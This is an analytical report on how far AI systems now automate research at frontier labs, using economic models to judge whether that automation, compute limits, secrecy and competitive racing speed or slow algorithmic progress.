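In August, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent. None of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

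The 26 percent is Claude's share of the work, which is different from a gain in speed. If Claude did that share instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, the whole would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of only 1.35x. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because cheap agents do many jobs that nobody would have bothered with before.

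Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The company admits that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The timing also calls for some caution, since Anthropic published its investor prospectus five weeks later.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration*, saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and decide what to research. OpenAI was again judging its own work, and according to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. A system that needs this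 much help may still save time, but less than OpenAI's definition suggests.

### How much work the agents really add

Staff surveys give the largest estimates. Anthropic's technical staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. In a separate survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. Even if the 4x figure were right, it would apply only to labour. If labour has a weight of one-third in a lab's research effort, a 4x gain would multiply that effort by about 1.6 (4^(1/3)), and a 1.4x gain would raise it by only 12 percent.

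Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is very likely too high. METR (2026) was also unconvinced by an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and criticised its sample size, framing and coarse questions. People seem to be bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

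In tests, recent models generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but they often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models' success rate on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research from the original code and data, rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to close to the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is useful research work, but it is much easier than deciding what to study.

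Outside researchers have begun to check the companies' claims using internal evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, so in this case competition made it harder to find out how much competition speeds up research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes public evidence on the subject as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

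The evidence as a whole strongly suggests that AI now does a useful amount of research work at the leading labs. It doesn't support a precise estimate of the gain in total research effort, but that gain is probably well below 4x.

### From scarce people to scarce chips

With AI labour, bigger budgets should raise pay less, since a lab that can't hire another programmer can run another agent instead. But people still have to decide what the agents should do and check their work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

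Tadepalli models this problem by dividing research into tasks that AI can do and tasks only people can do. Extra work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another. The supply of AI labour, measured in human researchers, depends on how many chips run the agents and how much work each chip does. The table shows the research output of a lab with a fixed human staff, as a multiple of what the staff would produce without AI. It uses Tadepalli's formula and the paper's value for how easily work on one task can replace work on another (an elasticity of 0.61).

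| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the human staff | 2x | 2x |
| Nine times the human staff | 4.2x | 10x |
| Unlimited | 5.9x | about 370x |

If AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited chips won't raise output above 5.9 times its original level, because people can't do the other half fast enough. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks but the lab has few chips, output only doubles, because the lab can't run enough agents. Chips therefore become the main limit once AI can do most of the work. Human review was still slowing Anthropic down while it was running tens of thousands of agents, so people probably remain an important limit for now.

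Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments, although agents that produce more ideas also need more chips to test them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard model in which labour and experiment compute are both necessary. If the two start with equal weight, research output is

R = (½E^ρ + ½N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

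where E is experiment compute, N is all research labour, human and AI, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. Both start at 1. With ρ at −0.2 and E fixed, ten times as much labour raises output by 2.8x and a thousand times as much raises it by about 10x. Unlimited labour raises it by about 30x and no further. If compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half, as in the estimate for OpenAI, the ceiling is only 7.6x.

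Nobody knows whether −0.2 is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour replaces compute. Labour replaces compute fairly easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in the version that allows for the need to test ideas on ever larger models. If the second version is closer to the truth, a developer that spends its extra money on agents will soon need more chips for experiments, and chips take a year or more to arrive.

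The labs could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

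## How research effort turns into better algorithms

Doubling research effort less than doubles the pace of progress, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Economists describe both effects with an equation they developed to explain economic growth, and most models of AI progress now use some version of it.

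### The research equation

Growth models from around 1990 assumed that a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by a fixed percentage every year, so more researchers would mean faster growth. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had risen about fivefold since 1950, while economic growth had not sped up. He proposed a more flexible equation, which looks like this when applied to AI:

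dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it improves, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The duplication parameter λ determines how much a rise in simultaneous research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is 0.5, it multiplies the rate by only √2, or about 1.41.

The diminishing-returns parameter β is easier to understand after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of efficiency:

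g_A = θ · R^λ / A^β

If β is 1, the same research effort improves algorithms by half as large a percentage once they are twice as efficient.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues tested this idea on several industries in 2020. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress in chips had become much harder, but research still produced large gains. Over about four decades, chip density doubled roughly 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times.

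Rearranging the equation and adding up progress since some starting date gives

A^β = A₀^β + βθ · ∫R^λ dt

where A₀ is efficiency at the start and the integral is the sum of all useful work since then. Today's algorithms therefore depend on accumulated research, and a single year of extra effort matters less when a lot of research has come before it. Suppose β is 1 and a constant research effort raises efficiency from 1 to 2 in the first year. It then reaches 3 in the second year and 4 in the third, so the yearly improvement falls from 100 percent to 50 and then 33.

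For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, effort has to grow too. The growth rate g_A stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that

g_A = (λ/β) · g_R

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research. If it is 1, efficiency eventually doubles each time effort doubles. For chips, the ratio was about 5.

### What a one-off doubling of effort is worth

Suppose research effort is already growing 2.3x a year (0.85 a year in logarithmic terms), about as fast as OpenAI's staff grew after the release of ChatGPT. If a race then immediately doubles effort, and effort keeps growing at its old rate, it will always be twice what it would have been without the race.

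The time gained comes from comparing the useful work that each world has accumulated. If t is the number of years since the race began, the world without a race has done the same amount of work by year T, where

e^(0.85λT) − 1 = 2^λ · (e^(0.85λt) − 1)

If λ is 0.5, developers in a race have algorithms after one year that are 3.8 months ahead of where they would otherwise be. The gain rises to 6.0 months after two years and 8.8 months after five, and it never exceeds ln 2/0.85 years, or about 9.8 months.

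The gain always stays below 0.82 years of progress, because effort would have doubled in that time anyway. Racing developers put in as much effort as they otherwise would have 0.82 years later, but they start with less accumulated research than they would have had by then. They make up this shortfall gradually, so the gain starts at zero and rises toward 0.82 years.

Neither β nor the returns to research affects the time gained, because developers must do the same amount of useful work to get from today's algorithms to any particular better ones, with or without a race. The returns determine how much better the algorithms are at a given date. If returns are 0.5, algorithms in the racing world are, in the long run, 1.41 times as efficient as they would have been without a race. The ratio is 2 if returns are 1, and 3.7 if returns are 1.9.

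With less duplication, the gain comes sooner, but its maximum stays the same. With λ at 1, the gain is already 6.4 months after one year. Faster underlying growth in research effort lowers the maximum, to 7.6 months if effort was already growing 3x a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. If effort would otherwise have stayed flat, the gain has no maximum. With λ at 0.5, doubling effort then makes research permanently 1.41 times as fast, so ten years of progress takes about seven.

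A short race has little lasting effect on algorithmic progress. If research effort returns to its old path after one year, the gain of 3.8 months shrinks to less than one month by the fifth year, because the effort in later years is much larger than the extra work done in that one year.

A race could instead raise the growth rate of effort, for example if each developer responds to a rival's budget increase with a larger one. The gain then starts small but keeps rising. The table compares the two cases with λ = 0.5.

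| Years since the race began | Gain if effort doubles once | Gain if effort grows 3x a year instead of 2.3x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 months | 0.7 months |
| 2 | 6.0 months | 2.4 months |
| 5 | 8.8 months | 10.8 months |
| 10 | 9.7 months | 27.9 months |

Faster growth overtakes the one-off doubling after a little more than four years. But sustaining it through the tenth year would require 12 times as much effort as without a race, and developers might run out of money, chips or researchers well before then. If human-level AI is only two or three years away, an early jump in effort matters more than faster growth.

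These gains are for algorithms alone. If human-level AI depends on effective compute, the number of chips matters as well, and less time is saved. Suppose returns are 1 and the stock of chips grows 3.3x a year with or without a race. Effective compute then grows about 7.7x a year, so algorithms that are twice as efficient bring a given level of effective compute forward by only about four months.

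### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate returns in two main ways. They either fit the research equation to data on progress and effort over time, or assume steady growth and divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied the first approach to several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data came from the chess program Stockfish, for which they estimated returns of about 0.83. Their estimates were much less certain for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error), and two kinds of problem-solving software used well beyond AI.

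Ho and Parker Whitfill later applied a similar method to AI, including language models, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in an area. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues treat these estimates as the main evidence on the subject.

The division method is simpler. Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic progress of 3x a year and growth in research effort of 3x a year, which gives returns of 1. Tadepalli divides logarithmic efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86 and gets 1.07.

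| Area | Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | *Estimating Idea Production* | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming (planning and allocation problems) | *Estimating Idea Production* | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | *Estimating Idea Production* | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | *Estimating Idea Production* | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | *Estimating Idea Production* | 3.5 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
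| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI at frontier labs | Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | None given |
| AI, mainly the cost of running models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95 percent intervals, and the others are 90 percent intervals. Most of them include 1.

The estimate from Cunningham and colleagues is less precise than it looks. The same division gives returns of 2.1 if algorithms improve 10x a year, Epoch AI's best guess, but 0.83 if they improve 2.5x a year, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests for frontier models. Tadepalli finds that uncertainty about efficiency growth matters more to his results than all his other inputs combined.

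*Estimating Idea Production* also warns that dividing growth rates probably overstates returns substantially for chess. The research equation shows one way this could happen. When progress is slowing, efficiency is still growing faster than current effort can sustain, so the division gives too high a figure. Cunningham and colleagues reply in effect that algorithmic progress in AI has been fairly steady. This reasonably defends the method for the past decade, but the defence will no longer hold if AI starts to speed up its own development.

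Tadepalli's estimate of returns, 0.86, is based on a measure of effort that includes staff but not the chips they use for experiments. With those chips included, effort grows by about 1.15 a year and the estimate falls to 0.8. The broader measure suits a race better, since a larger budget buys both people and chips.

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ are also oddly high, with a central value of 1.40 when averaged across three areas of AI, according to Chan and colleagues. This would mean that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if working at the same time created extra ideas instead of wasting effort. A more likely explanation is that chips became more plentiful as the number of researchers grew, so some of the progress attributed to researchers was made possible by the chips. If so, the returns of 1.2 to 1.9 are probably too high as well.

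Other omissions could make these estimates too low. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates cover only pre-training and miss improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use. Returns of about 1 therefore seem a fair central guess for AI, but 0.5 or 2 would not be surprising.

### Gains that depend on more compute

All these estimates assume that researchers would have made the same algorithmic progress with fewer chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the strongest reason to doubt this, because it attributes most of the measured gains between 2012 and 2023 to methods, such as the transformer, that work better in larger training runs.

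The researchers conclude that developers who train the largest models have seen efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while developers of small models have seen improvement closer to the much slower pace of hardware progress. Cunningham and colleagues report the researchers' figures as 2.5x a year at the frontier and 1.5x a year at small scale.

Tadepalli calculates how much progress remains after excluding every method whose advantage changes with scale. The total gain over the 11 years is a factor of 6,930. Methods that depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6, or about 9 percent a year. Dividing that rate by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives returns to research of about 0.1 instead of 1.07.

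A return of 0.1 is too pessimistic for a race in which compute keeps growing, because developers benefit from methods that work best at large scale. It is more relevant if the chip supply stops growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that algorithmic progress could slow substantially in that case, whether the cause is an energy shortage, a broken supply chain or regulation.

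Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model in which capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

where T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A to 200 changes nothing, because the company doesn't have enough compute to benefit from the better algorithms. If it then doubles T as well, capability rises to 40,000. In this model, a race that paid only for more researchers would fill a shelf with methods that nobody could use yet.

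Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to get larger. If compute had been fixed, researchers might have looked for ways to get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. On this view, the historical record is better evidence of which problems researchers chose to solve than of what they could have achieved.

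An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), found little sign of such scale effects. Its model allowed newer methods to gain more from extra data and larger models, but this effect grew by only an estimated 0.001 to 0.01 a year. A version of the model in which all progress came from this effect predicted performance about as poorly as a version with no algorithmic progress.

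That test was indirect. It looked for a small, smooth change every year among models that differed in many other ways, so it might well have missed a single large change such as the switch to transformers. In the newer work, researchers trained old and new designs side by side, which gives better evidence that scale effects exist. Estimates of their size at the frontier still depend on a long extrapolation. A developer that raises its research effort without raising its compute should therefore expect less algorithmic progress than the one-off doubling example suggests.

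### The dispute over experiments

Scale may also matter while researchers are still testing a method. A developer with many researchers and few chips can make progress only if small experiments show which ideas work.

Suppose, for example, that a company has a million chip-days a year for experiments, and its largest training run also takes a million chip-days. If each idea needs a test 1 percent as large as that run, the company can test 100 ideas a year. Then its researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms. If tests of the old quality are still good enough, each one now takes half as much compute, and the company can test 200 ideas a year. But if each test must still use 1 percent as much compute as the largest run, the number stays at 100, even if the company buys ten times as many chips for both experiments and training.

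Whitfill and Wu faced the same question when they estimated how easily labour can replace compute. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is 0 if labour can't replace compute at all. If it is above 1, adding labour alone can keep raising research output without limit. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, and −0.10 when they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest training runs. A negative elasticity makes no sense here, but 0 is well within the margin of error. The result therefore depends almost entirely on an assumption that their data could not test.

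Chan and colleagues point out that developers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones. More research could improve those predictions. Developers could also shift towards methods that need less compute, and some code improvements need no experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need in the past. That last argument holds only if experiments don't have to grow along with the largest training runs, which is the point in dispute.

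The transformer somewhat supports the more optimistic view. Its advantage over older LSTM networks was already about sixfold in the smallest runs that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared. A researcher with few chips could have seen that it was better, though not how much better it would become. Other methods may show no advantage at small scale, and a company short of chips would probably discard some of them.

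### When AI research becomes self-sustaining

So far, the example has taken research effort as given. If AI systems do part of the research, better algorithms also raise research effort, which improves algorithms further. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster without any growth in the number of human researchers, compute or other outside inputs.

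Forethought explains the condition with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

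Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers. Two AI researchers finish them in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In the model, progress becomes infinite after eight months. Real progress would reach physical limits first, but algorithms could improve a great deal before then. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether each doubling takes less or more than twice as much research as the last.

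The research equation gives the same result. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, effort is proportional to algorithmic efficiency, so R can be replaced by A:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate then rises over time if λ is greater than β, which means that returns to research are greater than 1. Most of the central estimates in the table are slightly above 1, which is why they attract so much attention.

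The speed of the acceleration depends on λ and β separately. Using Ho and Whitfill's averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. If λ is 0.5 instead and returns to research stay the same, their method gives about three years and eight months. The faster figure depends on a λ of 1.40, which is implausibly high.

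### Why the loop is probably still too weak

AI does not yet do all the research at any company, so Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that also covers partial automation. They multiply three numbers: the returns to research, how much research effort rises for a given gain in AI capability, and how much capability rises for a given gain in algorithmic efficiency. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

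The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability by combining scores on many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 4.5 ECI points. If returns to research effort are 1, that gain must double research effort for the next doubling to take no longer than the last, which means about 15 percent more effort per point.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent.

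Even 9 percent is probably much too high, because the survey figure is doubtful and covers only human work. If human work has a weight of one-third in research effort, the gain falls to about 3 percent per point.

A separate calculation gives a similar answer. Cunningham and colleagues cite older estimates that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI model. If a company spends 10 percent of its research budget on running AI models as researchers, each point would then raise its research effort by 1.5 to 3 percent. For each point to raise research effort by 15 percent, the company would have to spend half its budget on these models at the higher estimate, or all of it at the lower one. Either share is probably far more than companies spend on them now.

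The threshold is less certain than these comparisons suggest, because it assumes that returns to research are 1. If they are 1.9, the central estimate for language models, the threshold drops to about 8 percent, slightly below the 9 percent implied by Anthropic's staff survey. The loop would still be too weak at 3 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to grow as AI takes over more of the research, so an average since early 2025 may understate the loop's current strength.

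Tadepalli examines whether recent trends would eventually produce a self-sustaining acceleration if they continued. In his model, AI must become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and learn new ones fast enough, or a shortage of chips or people will hold research back.

Tadepalli estimates the second requirement from the length of tasks AI can complete. Each time that length doubles, AI can take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. That is more than fast enough, at 3.45 against a threshold of 1. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold, at 1.07. When he varies all his inputs within their plausible ranges, both requirements hold in 49 percent of cases. He warns against treating this as a probability, and his model leaves out experiment compute, which could be the tightest limit.

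The two papers are compatible, since Cunningham and colleagues look at how strong the loop is now and Tadepalli looks at where the trends lead. Neither rules out a burst of progress that later stalls. Suppose a training method has two parts that each account for half the cost. If AI reduces the cost of one part to zero, the method becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress has to come from the other part.

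METR ran an experiment with AI agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but had almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on one well-defined task, so it is only weak evidence about research in general.

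A race could strengthen the loop by leading developers to spend more of their budgets on AI researchers. A one-off doubling of the effort from people and chips would still gain at most 0.82 years if that effort would have grown 2.3x a year anyway and AI multiplied it by the same amount with or without the race. The limit disappears if AI can sustain its own progress after the supply of people and chips has stopped growing. With λ at 0.5, a developer that had acquired twice as many of both because of the race would then progress 1.41 times as fast for as long as the acceleration lasted.

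## How secrecy, duplication and haste change the yield of research

The calculations so far use the same value of the duplication parameter λ with and without a race. But a race may change how much progress a given amount of effort brings. Rivals that pursue the same idea repeat more of each other's work, which lowers λ. They may also hide findings that others could have built on, or rush experiments that somebody later has to redo. If these effects are large enough, a race could slow progress for a time even though it raises research effort.

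### The fall in publication

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and any rival could use it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data, training compute and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

Google became more secretive too. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, had told researchers to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about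 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed their questions.

These examples show that the leading developers disclose less about their best models, but not how many useful findings they withhold. A race to human-level AI is also only one possible reason for the secrecy. Any company with a profitable product has secrets to keep from competitors, and OpenAI also cited safety.

### How much the secrets are worth

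If secret methods matter a lot, developers that have them should get better models from the same compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for such differences among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer.

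Progress shared by all developers made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last periods in the data. Differences between developers were larger, at up to 61 times. The table shows the differences the regression implies between some developers and small developers.

| Developer | Compute efficiency | Statistically significant at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61x | Yes |
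| Microsoft | 60.5x | Yes |
| xAI | 13x | No |
| OpenAI | 10x | No |
| Anthropic | 9x | No |
| Google | 6x | Yes |
| Meta | 5x | No |
| DeepSeek | 2.3x | No |

The developers at the top are not the most secretive. Microsoft has published papers on how it trained its small Phi models on synthetic, textbook-style text. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, one of its models, by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left. The compute figure that Mertens and colleagues use for Minitron 4B is about enough for the retraining alone, so it seems to leave out the much larger amount of compute used to train the original model. Their "secret sauce" also includes good data and engineering. The 61x figure is therefore a poor measure of what developers keep secret.

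At the frontier, compute mattered far more. The best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30 percent, and the best model of the last period, GPT-4.5, scored 85 percent with nearly 5,000 times the training compute. The researchers attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute, but they had to rely on outside estimates of compute for many closed models, and they left out reasoning models. When they added ten reasoning models back, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale.

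Even a tenfold advantage would be valuable. If frontier algorithms improve by 3x to 6x a year, a follower would need between 1.3 and 2.1 years to catch up unaided. But after adjusting for compute and release date, the researchers found that even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of that difference is probably specialisation, and some may be luck that the developer could not repeat.

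### What wartime secrecy did to later inventions

The regression can't show what would have happened if developers had published more, but American patents from the Second World War provide better evidence. The US patent office ordered more than 11,000 applications to be kept secret, then lifted nearly all the orders in November 1945. Secrecy could therefore last from five years for an invention from 1940 to only months for one from 1945.

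*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compared secret patents with others of the same type and year. Among companies outside the government's war research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference was clearest in citations from patents that other inventors filed three to four years after the original, and then it faded. Long secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on inventions without permanently suppressing the ideas.

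Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect for contractors in the war research programme, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. If so, secrecy does less harm when the people best able to use a finding have access to it. A large AI lab can share findings among its own researchers, but many of the other people who could use them work for its rivals.

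The wartime orders are an imperfect comparison for AI because they also stopped companies from selling their inventions. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues. Some follow-up work may therefore have been missing because it would have earned nothing. AI developers can sell a model while hiding how they made it, and rivals can at least learn from the product what is possible.

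### How findings leak

Staff who move between labs take knowledge with them. California law voids almost all agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, calculated in 2025 that OpenAI kept only 67 percent of its new staff for two years, compared with 80 percent at Anthropic. Britain allows more restrictions on such moves, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some British staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year after they left. This delays the spread of knowledge without stopping it, but a year is a long delay in a field that changes as fast as AI.

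Rivals can also work out a method themselves once they know it exists. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek published the weights of R1 (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a description of its training, which made the basic method public.

A model's abilities can also leak when a rival trains on its outputs, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is accurate, the developers could copy some of Claude's abilities without learning how Anthropic had produced them. Distillation mainly helps followers catch up.

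These leaks suggest that a basic method often stays secret for months rather than years. Details such as data mixtures and failed experiments probably leak more slowly, and a list of failures can be very useful to a rival about to repeat them.

### Crowding into the best ideas

Even if developers published everything, competition could lead too many of them to pursue the same idea. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) illustrates this with two researchers and two problems. In a slightly altered version of the example, one problem is worth 3 and the other 1.5. A researcher working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same problem have a combined chance of 1/2.

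If the researchers work on different problems, the expected value of their work is 3/8 × (3 + 1.5), or 1.69. If both work on the better problem, it is only 1.5. But the researcher on the lesser problem expects to earn 0.56 and would expect 0.75, half of 1.5, after switching, so both work on the better problem. Half of the second researcher's 0.75 is value that the first would have expected to earn by working on that problem alone.

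Solving the valuable problem is also less urgent than competitors think. If nobody solves it this year, somebody still can next year, so the value isn't lost. A planner would take this into account, but a competitor knows that next year's winner will probably be someone else.

Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that the best allocation of researchers could be worth up to about 20 percent more than the competitive one if researchers never change problems. If they do change problems and each move costs $1 million, a rough calculation based on patent values puts the competitive outcome at only 28 percent of the best one. In the long-run version of the model behind that figure, the entire loss is the cost of moving researchers after someone else has solved their problem, and researchers solve the same problems at the same rate under both allocations. This cost would slow research only if moving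 took up time that researchers would otherwise have spent on discoveries.

Secrecy makes crowding worse. The two economists note that competitors often have to go through the same intermediate steps, and each keeps its results from the others. A single AI lab can tell two of its teams not to run the same experiment, but three labs can't coordinate like that without sharing their plans.

### Choosing quick projects

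A race can also favour ideas that produce results soon. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) studied this in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when companies could work on vaccines or on treatments, which were usually quicker to develop but less valuable.

After the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on March 11, 2020, companies began projects about six times as fast as before. Vaccines' share of new projects fell from 46 to 19 percent. Part of this drop came from newcomers with little vaccine experience, but the share also fell among experienced companies, from 76 to 51 percent. The number of new vaccine projects per day stayed about the same, so the rush added treatments without replacing vaccine projects.

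The economists then estimated that a planner would have chosen vaccines for 140 of the 347 projects in their data instead of 81, or 74 percent more. Racing accounted for only about a tenth of this gap. Most of it arose because companies expected to earn much less from a vaccine than it was worth to society. The gap was smaller for the choice between new compounds and existing drugs, and racing accounted for 34 percent of it.

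Expectations about rivals had a larger effect in the model than that tenth suggests. With companies able to earn the full social value of their inventions, 166 would have chosen vaccines if they had expected few competitors, and 108 if they had expected many from the start. These numbers depend on rough assumptions, including that the race ends with the first successful vaccine or treatment, although several vaccines and treatments found buyers.

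An AI developer that expects a rival's release next month may likewise prefer a small improvement to its current model over a new design that needs two years. This preference is strongest if each release wins customers. If only human-level AI brings a reward, a quick improvement is useful mainly as a step towards it, and a developer has less reason to neglect longer projects that would get it there first.

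### Faster and worse

The clearest measurements of haste come from biology. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, where scientists deposit the three-dimensional protein structures they have worked out. The archive records when teams worked on the same protein and has objective measures of quality, such as the finest detail the experiment could detect.

Hill and Stein used information available beforehand to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 percent more likely to be part of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished them more than two months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

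The economists tested whether work on important proteins was of lower quality only because those proteins are harder to study. They looked at federally funded groups whose job was to cover many kinds of protein and who cared less about publishing first. In those groups, quality fell less as a protein's potential rose, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers also said they would work faster and do fewer checks when told that a project was very competitive.

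Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but usually had to run a new experiment, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The damage was therefore mainly wasted effort. The first, rougher structure did arrive sooner, and for some uses a rough answer two months early is more useful than a better one later.

This happened even though the losing teams did not lose everything. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), the same two economists found that teams beaten to a structure received 21 percent fewer citations. AI developers may face a much larger penalty for coming second, so they could rush more. However, a faulty training method often shows up in the next model's scores, and a developer that wastes a large training run on a bad result bears the cost itself.

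### When duplication helps

Trying the same idea in two labs can be useful when nobody knows whether it will work, because the second attempt may succeed where the first failed. The table shows the case where three labs try it, each with an independent chance of success. The last column gives the λ at which tripling the effort would produce the same rise in expected successes.

| One lab's chance of success | Chance that at least one of three succeeds | Implied λ |
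|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 27 percent | 0.91 |
| 50 percent | 88 percent | 0.51 |
| 90 percent | 99.9 percent | 0.10 |

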